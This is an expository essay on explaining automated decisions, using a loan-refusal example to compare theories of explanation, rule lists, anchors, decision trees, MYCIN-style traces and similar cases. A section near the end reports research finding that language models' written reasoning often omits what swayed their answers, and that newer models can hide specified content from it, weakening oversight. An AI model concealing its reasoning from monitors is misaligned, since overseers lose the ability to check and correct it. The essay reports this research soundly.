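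His 2022 account also ranks explanations by depth. A deeper one answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which it can do by being more accurate, covering more cases (even ones that other models decide), or using more abstract terms. He borrows Woodward's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet one. "Because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at other reds too. But "because it was red, or food, or a tickle on the chin" is worse, because the additions are irrelevant to this peck. For Anna, "With your income and time in the job, we refuse anyone who owes more than about €6,700" would be deeper than the figure of €15,000 alone, and more useful if she is thinking of paying off some of her debt.

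Buijsman now thinks that, strictly speaking, we shouldn't talk about causes here, because a model is a mathematical object and would be the same on any computer. We can still ask what a function's output would be for other inputs. But equations can be solved in either direction, so the problem of Anna's income returns. Some philosophers answer that a different output doesn't determine a particular input, since Anna could reach 10 through more income or less debt. Buijsman isn't persuaded, because once someone has defined which changes count as smallest, a program can often find a single nearest set of inputs that would reverse a decision. And if Anna's debt and years are fixed, only one income gives a score of 10.

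His solution is to use the order in which a program runs. Any computer has to read Anna's income before it can calculate her score, and overwriting the score afterwards doesn't affect the income. This works for the loan example, but it doesn't remove causes entirely, because it relies on causal order in the machines that run the program. He accepts that it won't cover explanations that rest on theorems. One such theorem shows that, except in special cases, a model can't satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. It explains why developers keep running into trade-offs between them, but it has no steps that run in order.

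### Questions and the people who ask them

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that such a question has three parts. The *topic* is the fact to be explained. The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. The *relevance relation* is the kind of reason that would count as an answer. "Why is this conductor warped?" could mean why this conductor and not another, or why now and not before, and the asker could want a cause or a function. The answer has to be true and to favour the topic over the alternatives.

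If Anna is asking why the lender refused her and not her sister, who earns the same, her income can't be the answer. Peter Lipton later required an answer to cite a difference between the two cases. If she is asking why the lender refused her this year when it would have accepted her last year, the answer may be that it has raised the cut-off. She might also be asking for a different kind of reason (a different relevance relation), such as what the lender hopes to achieve by counting debt at all. If the lender chooses the contrast for her, it can give a true answer that doesn't address her question.

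Van Fraassen thought that context also accounted for the flagpole. In his story, someone designed a tower to cast a shadow of a particular length, so the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. Similarly, if Anna learns the formula and works extra shifts until she earns €42,500, exactly enough for 10 points, "because that gets her to 10" looks like a good explanation of her income. Kitcher and Salmon objected that the desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. They seem to be right, because Anna would have the same income even if the lender never scored her new application.

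They also complained that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. One could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules this out, but then his theory relies mostly on science to exclude bad explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that appealing to current science gives no guidance when people accept that a theory is true but dispute whether it explains something. Anna and the lender could easily agree on every figure but disagree about whether the figures answer her question. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) notes that for pragmatists like van Fraassen, no explanation is ideal in every context.

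Psychologists have studied what people ask for in practice. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and drew four main findings from them. People want to know why one thing happened instead of an alternative, which he calls the foil. They expect one or two causes, not all of them, and cognitive biases affect which ones they choose. They explain things as part of a conversation, based on what they think the other person believes. And they care less about probabilities than about causes, so a statistic tends not to satisfy them without a causal explanation. If the lender told Anna that a quarter of borrowers like her default, she would probably want to know why they do.

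Some of this evidence fits Woodward's theory. In an experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide, and found that people looked along the path a ball would have taken without the collision. Psychologists have also found that people prefer explanations that cite relationships that still hold when circumstances change. But colliding balls are much simpler than loan decisions, and the explanations people find satisfying may not be the ones they need. If the lender gave Anna only the one or two causes that sounded most natural to her, it might leave out the one she could change.

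### When the rule is already known

One objection applies to all these theories. Philosophers were thinking mainly of natural events, whose laws scientists have to discover. A lender already has its rule on file and can run it to find the outcome for any applicant, so the theories may seem to solve a problem that lenders don't have.

However, the standard counterexamples never depended on ignorance of the laws. People have understood the geometry of shadows since antiquity, and the flagpole is still a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a gas expanding into a larger container. Tracing the path of every one of its 6 × 10²³ molecules would leave out the important fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. An account in terms of temperature and volume includes that fact. Similarly, a record of every calculation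 that a neural network performed on Anna's application wouldn't show which other debts would also have led to a refusal. Someone who knows the rule exactly must still choose which facts to select from it, and Woodward's and van Fraassen's theories help more with that choice than Hempel's does.

Knowing the rule makes it much easier to check an explanation. A historian can't rerun a war without one of its causes, but the lender can rerun Anna's application with a smaller debt in a second. Anna can't do this unless the lender lets her, so she is in much the same position as a scientist who has one observation and doesn't know the law behind it.

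## Rules and decision trees

A rule states that the model gives a certain output whenever the features meet certain conditions. A lender that won't let Anna rerun her application can still give her a rule that covers it, such as "We refuse anyone who earns at most €30,000, owes at least €15,000 and has been in the job for less than three and a half years." Programmers wrote rules by hand for the expert systems of the 1970s, and training programs now derive them from data.

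A *rule set* is a collection of rules in no particular order. A lender might have five rules for refusing people and lend to anyone who meets none of them. With an *ordered rule list*, a program applies the first rule whose conditions hold, and a default rule at the end covers everyone else. In a *decision tree*, the program starts at the root by checking one feature, such as whether the applicant owes more than €10,000. The result determines what it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a decision. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, note that every rule list is a decision tree and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list, so the two differ more in how people read them than in what they can express.

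In a rule set, any refusal rule Anna meets explains why she was refused, and there may be several. In a list, the explanation is the first rule that applies to her, and in a tree it is her path, the series of conditions from the root to her leaf. A rule from a list can mislead when it is given alone. Suppose the list is "If the applicant owes nothing, lend. Otherwise, if she earns under €35,000, refuse. Otherwise, lend." A letter stating that the lender refuses people who earn under €35,000 would be false, because the lender accepts such people if they have no debts.

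### Two true rules for one refusal

Anna's lender uses a formula, but anyone who has the formula can work out rules from it. A *sufficient rule* is a set of conditions that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. If an applicant earns at most €30,000 and owes at least €15,000, she gets at most 12 − 9 = 3 points from income and debt. She needs at least seven more to reach 10, which takes three and a half years in the job. That produces the rule in the letter above. But if she earns at most €30,000 and has been in her job for at most a year, she gets at most 12 + 2 = 14 points from those two features, and any debt above €6,667 takes her below 10. So the lender could just as truthfully write, "We refuse anyone who earns at most €30,000, has been in the job for at most a year and owes more than €6,667."

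Both rules guarantee Anna's refusal, but one draws her attention to waiting and the other to paying off her debt. A third rule, with its limits on debt and time in the job set at Anna's own figures, would refuse anyone who earns under €42,500. Many other rules fall in between.

A sufficient rule can also include more conditions than it needs. "We refuse anyone who earns at most €30,000, owes at least €15,000 and has been in the job for less than two years" is also true. Anyone who meets all three conditions is refused, but someone who doesn't may be refused too. If Anna took the rule as advice and applied again after two years, she would score 12 − 9 + 4 = 7 and be refused again.

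Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give a formal version. Let *v* be the applicant's features, *κ* the model and *c* its decision. A set *X* of features is sufficient if

for every possible applicant *x*: if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for every feature *i* in *X*, then *κ*(*x*) = *c*

A set of features *X* is a *minimal sufficient reason* if their values guarantee the decision and dropping any feature from *X* would break that guarantee. For an applicant who earns €40,000 and owes nothing, income and debt form such a reason, because they give her 16 points before the lender counts her time in the job.

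The definition gives Anna a useless answer that just repeats her application. If any one of her three features were left free, some value of it would get her the loan, so her only minimal sufficient reason is that she earns exactly €30,000, owes exactly €15,000 and has been in her job for exactly one year. Izza and colleagues recognise this problem and allow ranges instead of exact values. In their example, from a tree that predicts reoffending, "two prior offences and aged 25" becomes "two or three prior offences and aged at most 25". The range for prior offences is still narrower than necessary, since they note that any number from two upwards would have been enough.

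### Anchors

For a model that nobody can follow, proving that a rule never fails may take too long. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, settle for rules that rarely fail. Their method needs only the ability to run the model, and a way of generating variations on the case in question. A rule *A* that is true of the case *x* is an *anchor* if

P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* ) ≥ *τ*

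where *f* is the model and *z* is a random variation. The probability on the left is the rule's *precision*, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold *τ* at 0.95. Its *coverage* is the probability that a random variation satisfies the rule at all. Among rules that are precise enough, they want the one with the greatest coverage.

The program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, all of them true of the case. At each step it estimates the precision of the candidate rules by running the model on samples, and keeps the ten best. Because these are estimates, *MAnchors* (2025) states the guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that the rule's precision reaches *τ*. Ribeiro and colleagues set *δ* at 0.05. The default software departs from the stated aim. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), it looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, because calculating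 coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

Suppose the model refuses 97% of the variations in which an applicant earns at most €30,000 and owes at least €15,000. Those two conditions would then be an anchor for Anna. The anchor is shorter than either of her sufficient rules, but it has exceptions because it leaves out time in the job, the one feature that would improve if Anna did nothing. Someone with her income and debt who has been in the job for four years scores 12 − 9 + 8 = 11 and gets the loan.

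Whether a rule counts as an anchor also depends on where the variations come from. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features in the rule fixed and copy the rest from another record. "She rents" would then almost certainly fail as an anchor, because the formula ignores housing and many of the copied records would get the loan. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) instead defines precision over the cases in the population that satisfy the rule. If 96% of tenants have large debts and are refused, "she rents" would pass with a precision of 96%, even though the letter giving renting as the reason would be false.

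Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method that gives each feature a weight. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's outputs on new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". On census data about incomes, students who had seen one anchor made predictions on only 43% of cases but got all of them right. With one LIME explanation, they made predictions on 89% of cases and got 68% of those right. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar (87% for anchors, 90% for LIME). On data about released prisoners, accuracy was about 98% after one explanation of either kind. The more consistent benefit of anchors was speed, since students answered faster with them throughout.

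Anchors work badly for borderline cases. For one man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Two anchors can also contradict each other, because the same case may satisfy one that predicts a good loan and another that predicts a bad loan. Sufficient rules can't contradict each other in this way because they have no exceptions.

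### Trees that imitate a model

An anchor covers only cases like the one in question. To describe a whole model, a developer can run it on many applicants and train a surrogate tree to predict its decisions from the same features, as *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) explains how CART, the standard algorithm, grows such a tree. CART splits the data using the feature and threshold that make the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, then repeats the procedure within each group.

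Suppose this produces a small tree for Anna's lender. The tree refuses everyone who owes more than €10,000 and earns under €40,000, and accepts everyone else. It gives the right result for Anna. But it refuses an applicant who earns €35,000, owes €12,000 and has been in his job for four years, even though his score is 14 − 7.2 + 8 = 14.8, well above the cut-off. It also accepts a debt-free applicant who has just started a job at €20,000, whom the lender would turn down with a score of 8.

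So the path Anna follows guarantees the tree's decision but not the lender's, even though the two agree in her case. Ribeiro and colleagues object to surrogates of whole models because a user can't tell where the simple model is faithful.

### Rules as the model itself

The problem disappears if the lender makes its decisions with the rules. Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions organisations should generally do this, or use some other interpretable model, instead of explaining a complex one afterwards. Her best-known example is a list that predicts whether someone will be rearrested within two years:

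1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

This is the complete model. Angelino and colleagues produced it with CORELS, a program that searches for the list with the lowest value of

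share of training cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

With *λ* at 0.01, each additional rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the program discards every list that begins a certain way as soon as it can show that none of them will beat the best one so far. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves that it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists built from a pool of candidate rules.

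Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, which needs more than 130 facts about a person. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two have similar rates of both kinds of error. This shows that the courts could do without COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about complex models, because Rudin suspects that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to follow, are a better comparison. Angelino and colleagues found that their lists were as accurate as random forests on the same data.

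Besides arguing that surrogates are unfaithful, Rudin raises practical objections to black boxes. If clerks enter 130 facts on each form with an error rate of 1%, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. A judge who can't see inside COMPAS may not realise that it ignores how serious the current crime is, and so may not allow for that herself. With the short list of rules, anyone can see that a 19-year-old man with no record is predicted to be rearrested purely because of his age and sex, and can argue about whether that is acceptable.

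She suggests two possible laws. One would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, which is weaker, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

Rudin's critics mostly accept that interpretable models are sometimes as good as black boxes, but disagree about how often and with what trade-offs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that building an accurate interpretable model takes a lot of specialist knowledge, so interpretability reduces efficiency. Rudin agrees that the work is needed but considers it a smaller burden than a flawed model. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that almost no rule-based system suits text or images, because they have too many features. *Transparent AI* (2025) similarly argues that simple models can do as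 well where the relationships are simple or well understood, but that the performance gap may be wider with high-dimensional data and subtle patterns.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability contentious, and reports that sceptics blame part of the confusion on the lack of an objective measure of interpretability.

Under Rudin's stricter law, whether a lender could keep its boosted trees depends on how small a performance gap counts as "equally well", and Rudin doesn't propose a margin. The gap that Kanziga and colleagues found on Taiwanese credit-card data would probably be large enough to let the lender keep them, but the smaller gap on their East African data might not be.

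### Conditions that a path doesn't need

Even when the model is a tree, a path through it can be a poor explanation. Izza and colleagues take an example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether someone will read a message. The person skips long messages and reads short ones that start a new thread. They read short follow-ups only if the author is known. The path for a short follow-up from a known author therefore has three conditions, but "it is a follow-up" is redundant because the person reads short messages from known authors either way.

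The condition does no harm there. But in the reoffending tree, one path to a prediction of rearrest includes the person's juvenile record, even though their age and number of priors already guarantee that prediction. A defendant who read that path would think the juvenile record had affected the prediction. The rule about low scorers who apply on a Tuesday has the same fault.

Some decision trees can't avoid paths with unnecessary conditions. If a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs, a tree has to check the signs one after another. An applicant who has only the last sign gets a path with ten conditions, although the tenth is sufficient for refusal and the other nine are just the absence of the other signs. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens whatever order the tree uses, and that with more signs the path can be any number of times longer than the sufficient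 reason.

Redundant conditions are also common in practice. In published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small, between 55% and 75% of paths contained at least one. Izza and colleagues also trained trees on public datasets with a commercial tool meant for interpretable models. The share of paths with redundant conditions was 73% on one lending dataset and 38% on a German one, but close to zero on some others. Their conclusion that decision trees aren't interpretable, if that means giving short explanations, goes too far. They had already published a fast test for redundant conditions in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), and their own algorithms remove the conditions in negligible time, so a lender only has to run such a program before writing the letter.

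### How long a set of rules can be

Rudin cites the finding from psychology that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two, and complains that older training methods may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. But she doesn't treat seven as a limit, and thinks the right measure of interpretability varies by field. The number may also matter less when the explanation comes in a letter, which the recipient can reread.

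Matching a formula exactly can take many rules. If Anna's lender recorded incomes up to €100,000 and debts up to €50,000 in whole thousands, and time in the job in whole years up to ten, it would need 507 rules for refusal to make the same decisions as its formula. One of them would refuse anyone who owes at least €15,000, has been in the job for at most a year and earns at most €42,000. Each combination of debt and years has its own income limit, and no single rule could replace two of them. The formula fits on one line because it lets more income make up for more debt at a fixed rate, which rules with thresholds can express only in small steps.

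Rudin notes that a large model made of rules can still give a short explanation of each decision. Nobody could take in all 507 rules, but Anna needs only one to explain her refusal. This works for a rule set, in which every rule holds independently of the others. In an ordered list, the 300th rule applies only to people who met none of the previous 299, so a full explanation would have to include those too. Even with a rule set, one rule would let Anna predict the refusal of everyone who meets it, but not what the lender does with anyone else.

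## Traces of the steps a system took

No rule, however accurate, describes what the lender's computer did with Anna's application. A rule states what would be enough for a refusal. A *trace* is a record of the steps the system went through, and Anna's takes five lines:

1. 4 × 3 = 12 (income)
2. 6 × 1.5 = 9 (debt)
3. 2 × 1 = 2 (years in the job)
4. 12 − 9 + 2 = 5
5. 5 is below 10, so refuse

Many sufficient rules cover Anna's refusal, but the computer ran only this one calculation. Two people can also fall under the same rule but have different traces. An applicant who earns €20,000, owes €20,000 and has been in his job for two years falls under the first rule in Anna's letter, as she does, but his score is 8 − 12 + 4 = 0. A trace also depends on how the program reaches its decision. If the lender replaced its formula with the 507 equivalent rules, Anna would still be refused, but her trace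 would consist of comparisons with thresholds instead of multiplications.

The five lines are faithful, and Anna can check each of them. She could use the weights they show to work out that a smaller debt would have got her the loan, though no line states this. The line for income, which raised her score, is as prominent as the line for debt, which lowered it. Like the formula, the lines don't show why the lender chose its weights and cut-off. Hempel would have accepted the formula and this derivation as a complete explanation, but the people who built the first programs with traces found that their users wanted more.

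### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. Its rules came from medical experts. One rule was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. To identify an organism, the program worked backwards from rules that had conclusions about identity. Each condition in those rules became a new goal, which the program pursued through further rules or by asking the doctor.

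A doctor could type WHY to find out why the program was asking a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. In response to WHY, it stated that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and displayed the rule it was working on, with the three conditions it had already established and the one it still needed. A second WHY moved up a level and showed that the program needed the category to determine the organism's identity. HOW went in the other direction, letting the doctor pick any condition on the screen and ask how the program had established it. For one condition it named the rule it had used, and for another it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

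The program could do this because it stored a trace, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. For every goal, the tree recorded which rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. A doctor could therefore also find out why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion, by seeing which conditions had blocked the rules leading to it. The program used templates to put its rules into English. Programmers built every rule from a library of about 60 basic functions, each with its own fill-in-the-blanks sentence, so the program could translate a new rule without anyone writing a description of it.

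If the lender's software worked like this, Anna could type WHY when it asked about her debts, and learn that it needed her answer to calculate her score. She could type WHY again and learn that it needed the score to decide about the loan. But she could not use WHY to ask what is wrong with having debts.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes running into this limit when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. MYCIN treated WHY only as "Why do you want this information?" His main example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program didn't contain this reason, so MYCIN could only show a puzzled student the rule itself. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert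 System"*, recalls that in 1975 he knew what all the words in the rule meant but still couldn't see why it was correct.

Clancey thought that the experts mostly hadn't skipped steps when they dictated the rule, so better interviews would have recovered little. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. Even a perfect trace of a doctor's thinking might therefore have left out the reason about teeth.

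Some of MYCIN's steps had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. So if it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason could be that rule 535 came before rule 543. Other steps had a reason that didn't appear in the trace. Certain rules checked that a patient was over 17 before they checked for alcoholism, because the people who wrote them assumed that children aren't alcoholics. When such a rule is translated into English, the patient's age looks like evidence about the infection.

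Adding the missing reasons raises the question of where to stop. Clancey expands the tetracycline rule into a short chain: the drug binds in growing bones, this discolours the teeth, discoloured teeth are undesirable, and so the doctor should not prescribe it. Each link could be expanded further, and the explanation would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth, because they already know why discoloured teeth are bad. Clancey finds "arbitrarily many levels of detail", and concludes that the right one depends on the purpose of the explanation and on what the recipient already knows.

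He also describes a program that added reasons of roughly this depth to MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacteria, the added reason was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader had to work out how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain.

By 1993 Clancey had stopped thinking of such reasons as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He wrote that people can give any number of rationalisations for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they use it. The same is probably true of the lender's weight of −6. Two managers might sincerely defend it for different reasons, one citing the default figures and the other the lender's duty not to push people further into debt.

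### A program that kept the reasons

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at MIT, recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reproduces an English trace of how the program responded to a patient's thyroid condition. The program added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a third list. Most of the trace describes changes to these lists, which are only record-keeping, and the reader has to infer that the program is going to cut the dose.

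In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the advisor and asked questions, which Swartout answered himself. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in the dose, and he explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The advisor couldn't have given that answer. Its programmers had relied on such facts when they wrote the code, but the code could run without them, just as someone can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

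Swartout's solution, called XPLAIN, used a second program to write the advisor and record how it did so. This program started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals until it reached steps a computer could carry out. It drew on medical facts, for example that too much calcium in the blood can cause the same dangerous heart rhythm as too much digitalis. It also used general principles, such as giving less of a drug to patients with a condition that makes its harmful effects worse. When a doctor asked why the advisor was lowering a dose, XPLAIN could find that step in the record, along with the facts and the principle that led to it.

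XPLAIN could therefore draw on two traces, one of the advisor's run and one of its construction. A lender could do the same if people had chosen its formula's weights for stated reasons. But if a training program set the weight of −6, the record of the formula's construction would be a long series of small adjustments, each making the formula fit past loans slightly better. Anna would learn from it how the weight was set, but not why people with debts fail to repay.

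### Rebuilding the account afterwards

The order in which a computer does things may also be a bad order for explaining them. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that existing explanation facilities offered little more than a trace, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved by a separate process that builds a new line of argument to the same conclusion. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, followed this approach in a tool that explains plans for machining parts. The tool builds its explanations from a formal and an informal knowledge base about the subject, without relying on the planning program's trace.

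Clancey describes doctors doing something similar. They tend to reach a diagnosis through loose associations between observations and conclusions, then turn to a causal story to prove it. For instance, they might add that the bacteria must have got into the patient's blood from the lungs. The story lets them check that everything fits, though it isn't how they found the diagnosis.

A rebuilt account can also be useful even if it is false. Clancey mentions that medical students learn to think of bacteria "eating glucose", which helps them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but students who remember it still read the test correctly.

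A false account is more of a problem for someone in Anna's position. Suppose a separate program, given her figures and the result, writes that her debts are too high because they come to half her yearly income. The formula never divides debt by income, though many lenders might find that reason sensible. Someone else with one year in the job who earned €80,000 and owed €40,000 would have the same ratio of debt to income, but would score 32 − 24 + 2 = 10 and get the loan.

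The lender could catch this mistake by running the formula on a few other applicants. It could test a better reconstruction the same way, such as the rule that the lender refuses anyone with Anna's income and time in the job who owes more than about €6,700. That limit doesn't appear in her trace either, but the rule is true of every applicant it covers. So an explanation can be faithful to what a model would do without following the model's steps. Somebody has to check such an explanation against the model, whereas a trace taken from the program's own record needs much less checking.

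### Complete or readable

A complete trace is faithful, but people can read one only if the program is small. A complete trace of a large neural network would be as useless to Anna as the memory printout that Sheh and Monteath describe. Chari and colleagues report the view that traces, like scientific explanations, may not be understandable to all users. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a detailed description of every step in an automated decision is not an adequate explanation. But anyone who shortens a trace to make it readable has to decide which steps matter, and the trace doesn't show which ones do.

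Even Anna's five lines are a selection, since they omit how the computer read her form, turned €30,000 into 3 and did the arithmetic in binary. Readers wouldn't need those steps. But if the lender had to fit the explanation into a text message, it could accurately quote either the line for debt or the line for years in the job, and its choice would influence her as much as the choice between two sufficient rules. The lender also has an interest in choosing the lines that are easiest to defend.

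MYCIN's designers avoided part of this problem by storing the whole history tree and letting the doctor choose which part to see by asking WHY or HOW. This works when recipients know what to ask and understand each entry. Doctors understand an entry such as "gram-negative", but a neural network's trace contains millions of multiplications, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. A lender could also keep the full trace for an auditor, who could confirm that the extract sent to Anna was accurate but would need some other standard to judge whether it was the right extract.

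### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out a series of steps in ordinary words, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. If a lender gave such a model its scoring policy and Anna's application, the model might well write the same five lines. This seems to offer a way out of the dilemma, because the text is readable and the model produces it on the way to the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by AI safety researchers, called such text a unique opportunity to watch for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

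MYCIN explained its decisions using a stored record of the rules it had run. A language model's steps are the calculations in its network, and those calculations produce the chain of thought. The text feeds into later calculations, because the model takes in the words it has already written before it picks the next one, much as a person uses scratch paper. But nothing guarantees that the text includes everything that influenced the answer. Swartout had a similar worry about the simplest explanation systems of his day, which displayed sentences that a programmer had typed in beforehand. Anyone could change the code without changing the sentences, so the two might not match.

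*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that swayed its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint that pointed to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought it was correct. If a model changed its answer to the hinted option, the hint was probably the reason, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

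Both models date from early 2025. The experiment tests an unfavourable case for written reasoning, because a model can follow a hint without working through any steps and so doesn't need to write the hint down. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the text has to include some of the steps, and it probably reveals more about how the model reached its answer. How much the text reveals therefore depends heavily on how much the model can do without writing.

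The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

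A Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), compares the change to learning mental arithmetic. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested managed problems of about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they did so less reliably over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

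Research at OpenAI suggests that the trend will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, which developers already aim for. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was not intentional.

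Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. That understanding, if achievable, might have provided a complete and readable trace. The team now works more on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly instead of relying on what it writes.

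Anna's score takes a few seconds of arithmetic, so even the models that AISI tested earlier could probably have reached a decision before writing anything. The text that followed might cite her debts even if they hadn't affected the decision. To find out whether they had, the lender would have to do roughly what Chen and colleagues did, and run the application again with only the debts changed. It would need to do this many times because the model's answers vary randomly.

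## Similar cases and prototypes

The lender could also answer Anna by finding a similar applicant in its files, without rerunning her application. A *case-based explanation* presents a similar past case and its outcome. In health care, the setting Chari and colleagues had in mind, it answers the question "To what other situations has this recommendation been applied?" A *prototype* is a typical example that represents a whole class, such as refused applicants, so it may not closely resemble Anna.

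Two past applicants serve as cases. Ben (not the Ben who owed only €5,000) earned and owed slightly more than Anna. Fay had the same income and debt as Anna but had been in her job longer.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €30,000 | €15,000 | 1 | 5 | Refused |
| Ben | €32,000 | €16,000 | 1 | 5.2 | Refused |
| Fay | €30,000 | €15,000 | 4 | 11 | Approved |

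A similar case need not have affected the model. An *influential training example* is a record that did, so the model's result for Anna would have been different if the developers had left it out. Suppose a training program set the lender's weights using past borrowers, including a few who owed over €90,000 and defaulted, and that without those few the weight for debt would have been −2 instead of −6, with everything else the same. Anna would then have scored 12 − 3 + 2 = 11 and got the loan. Her refusal therefore depends on those borrowers, even though they are nothing like her. Ben is very like her, but he had no influence on the model because the lender turned him down, so the program had no repayments of his to learn from.

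### Which case is the most similar

The simplest way to measure how far apart two applicants are is to add up the differences between their features, but the result depends on the units. In euros and years, Ben is 2,000 + 1,000 + 0 = 3,000 away from Anna and Fay is only 3 away, so the lender would show Fay's approval to Anna. But the lender's formula uses units of €10,000. In those units, Ben is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3 away and Fay is still 3 away, so the lender would show Ben's refusal to Anna instead. If the lender recorded money in thousands of euros, Ben and Fay would tie at 3.

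A common remedy is to divide each difference by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. This makes the units irrelevant, but which case is nearest then depends on the other applicants in the files. Suppose incomes and debts typically vary by €10,000. If time in the job typically varies by five years, Ben is 0.3 away and Fay 0.6. If it varies by fifteen years, Fay is 0.2 away and becomes the nearest.

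The lender could instead use the formula's weights, so that each difference counts according to its effect on the score. Ben would then be 4 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.4 away and Fay 2 × 3 = 6. This is probably the best measure for explaining the formula, and it ignores irrelevant facts such as whether an applicant rents. But a neural network has no fixed weight for each fact that the lender could use in this way.

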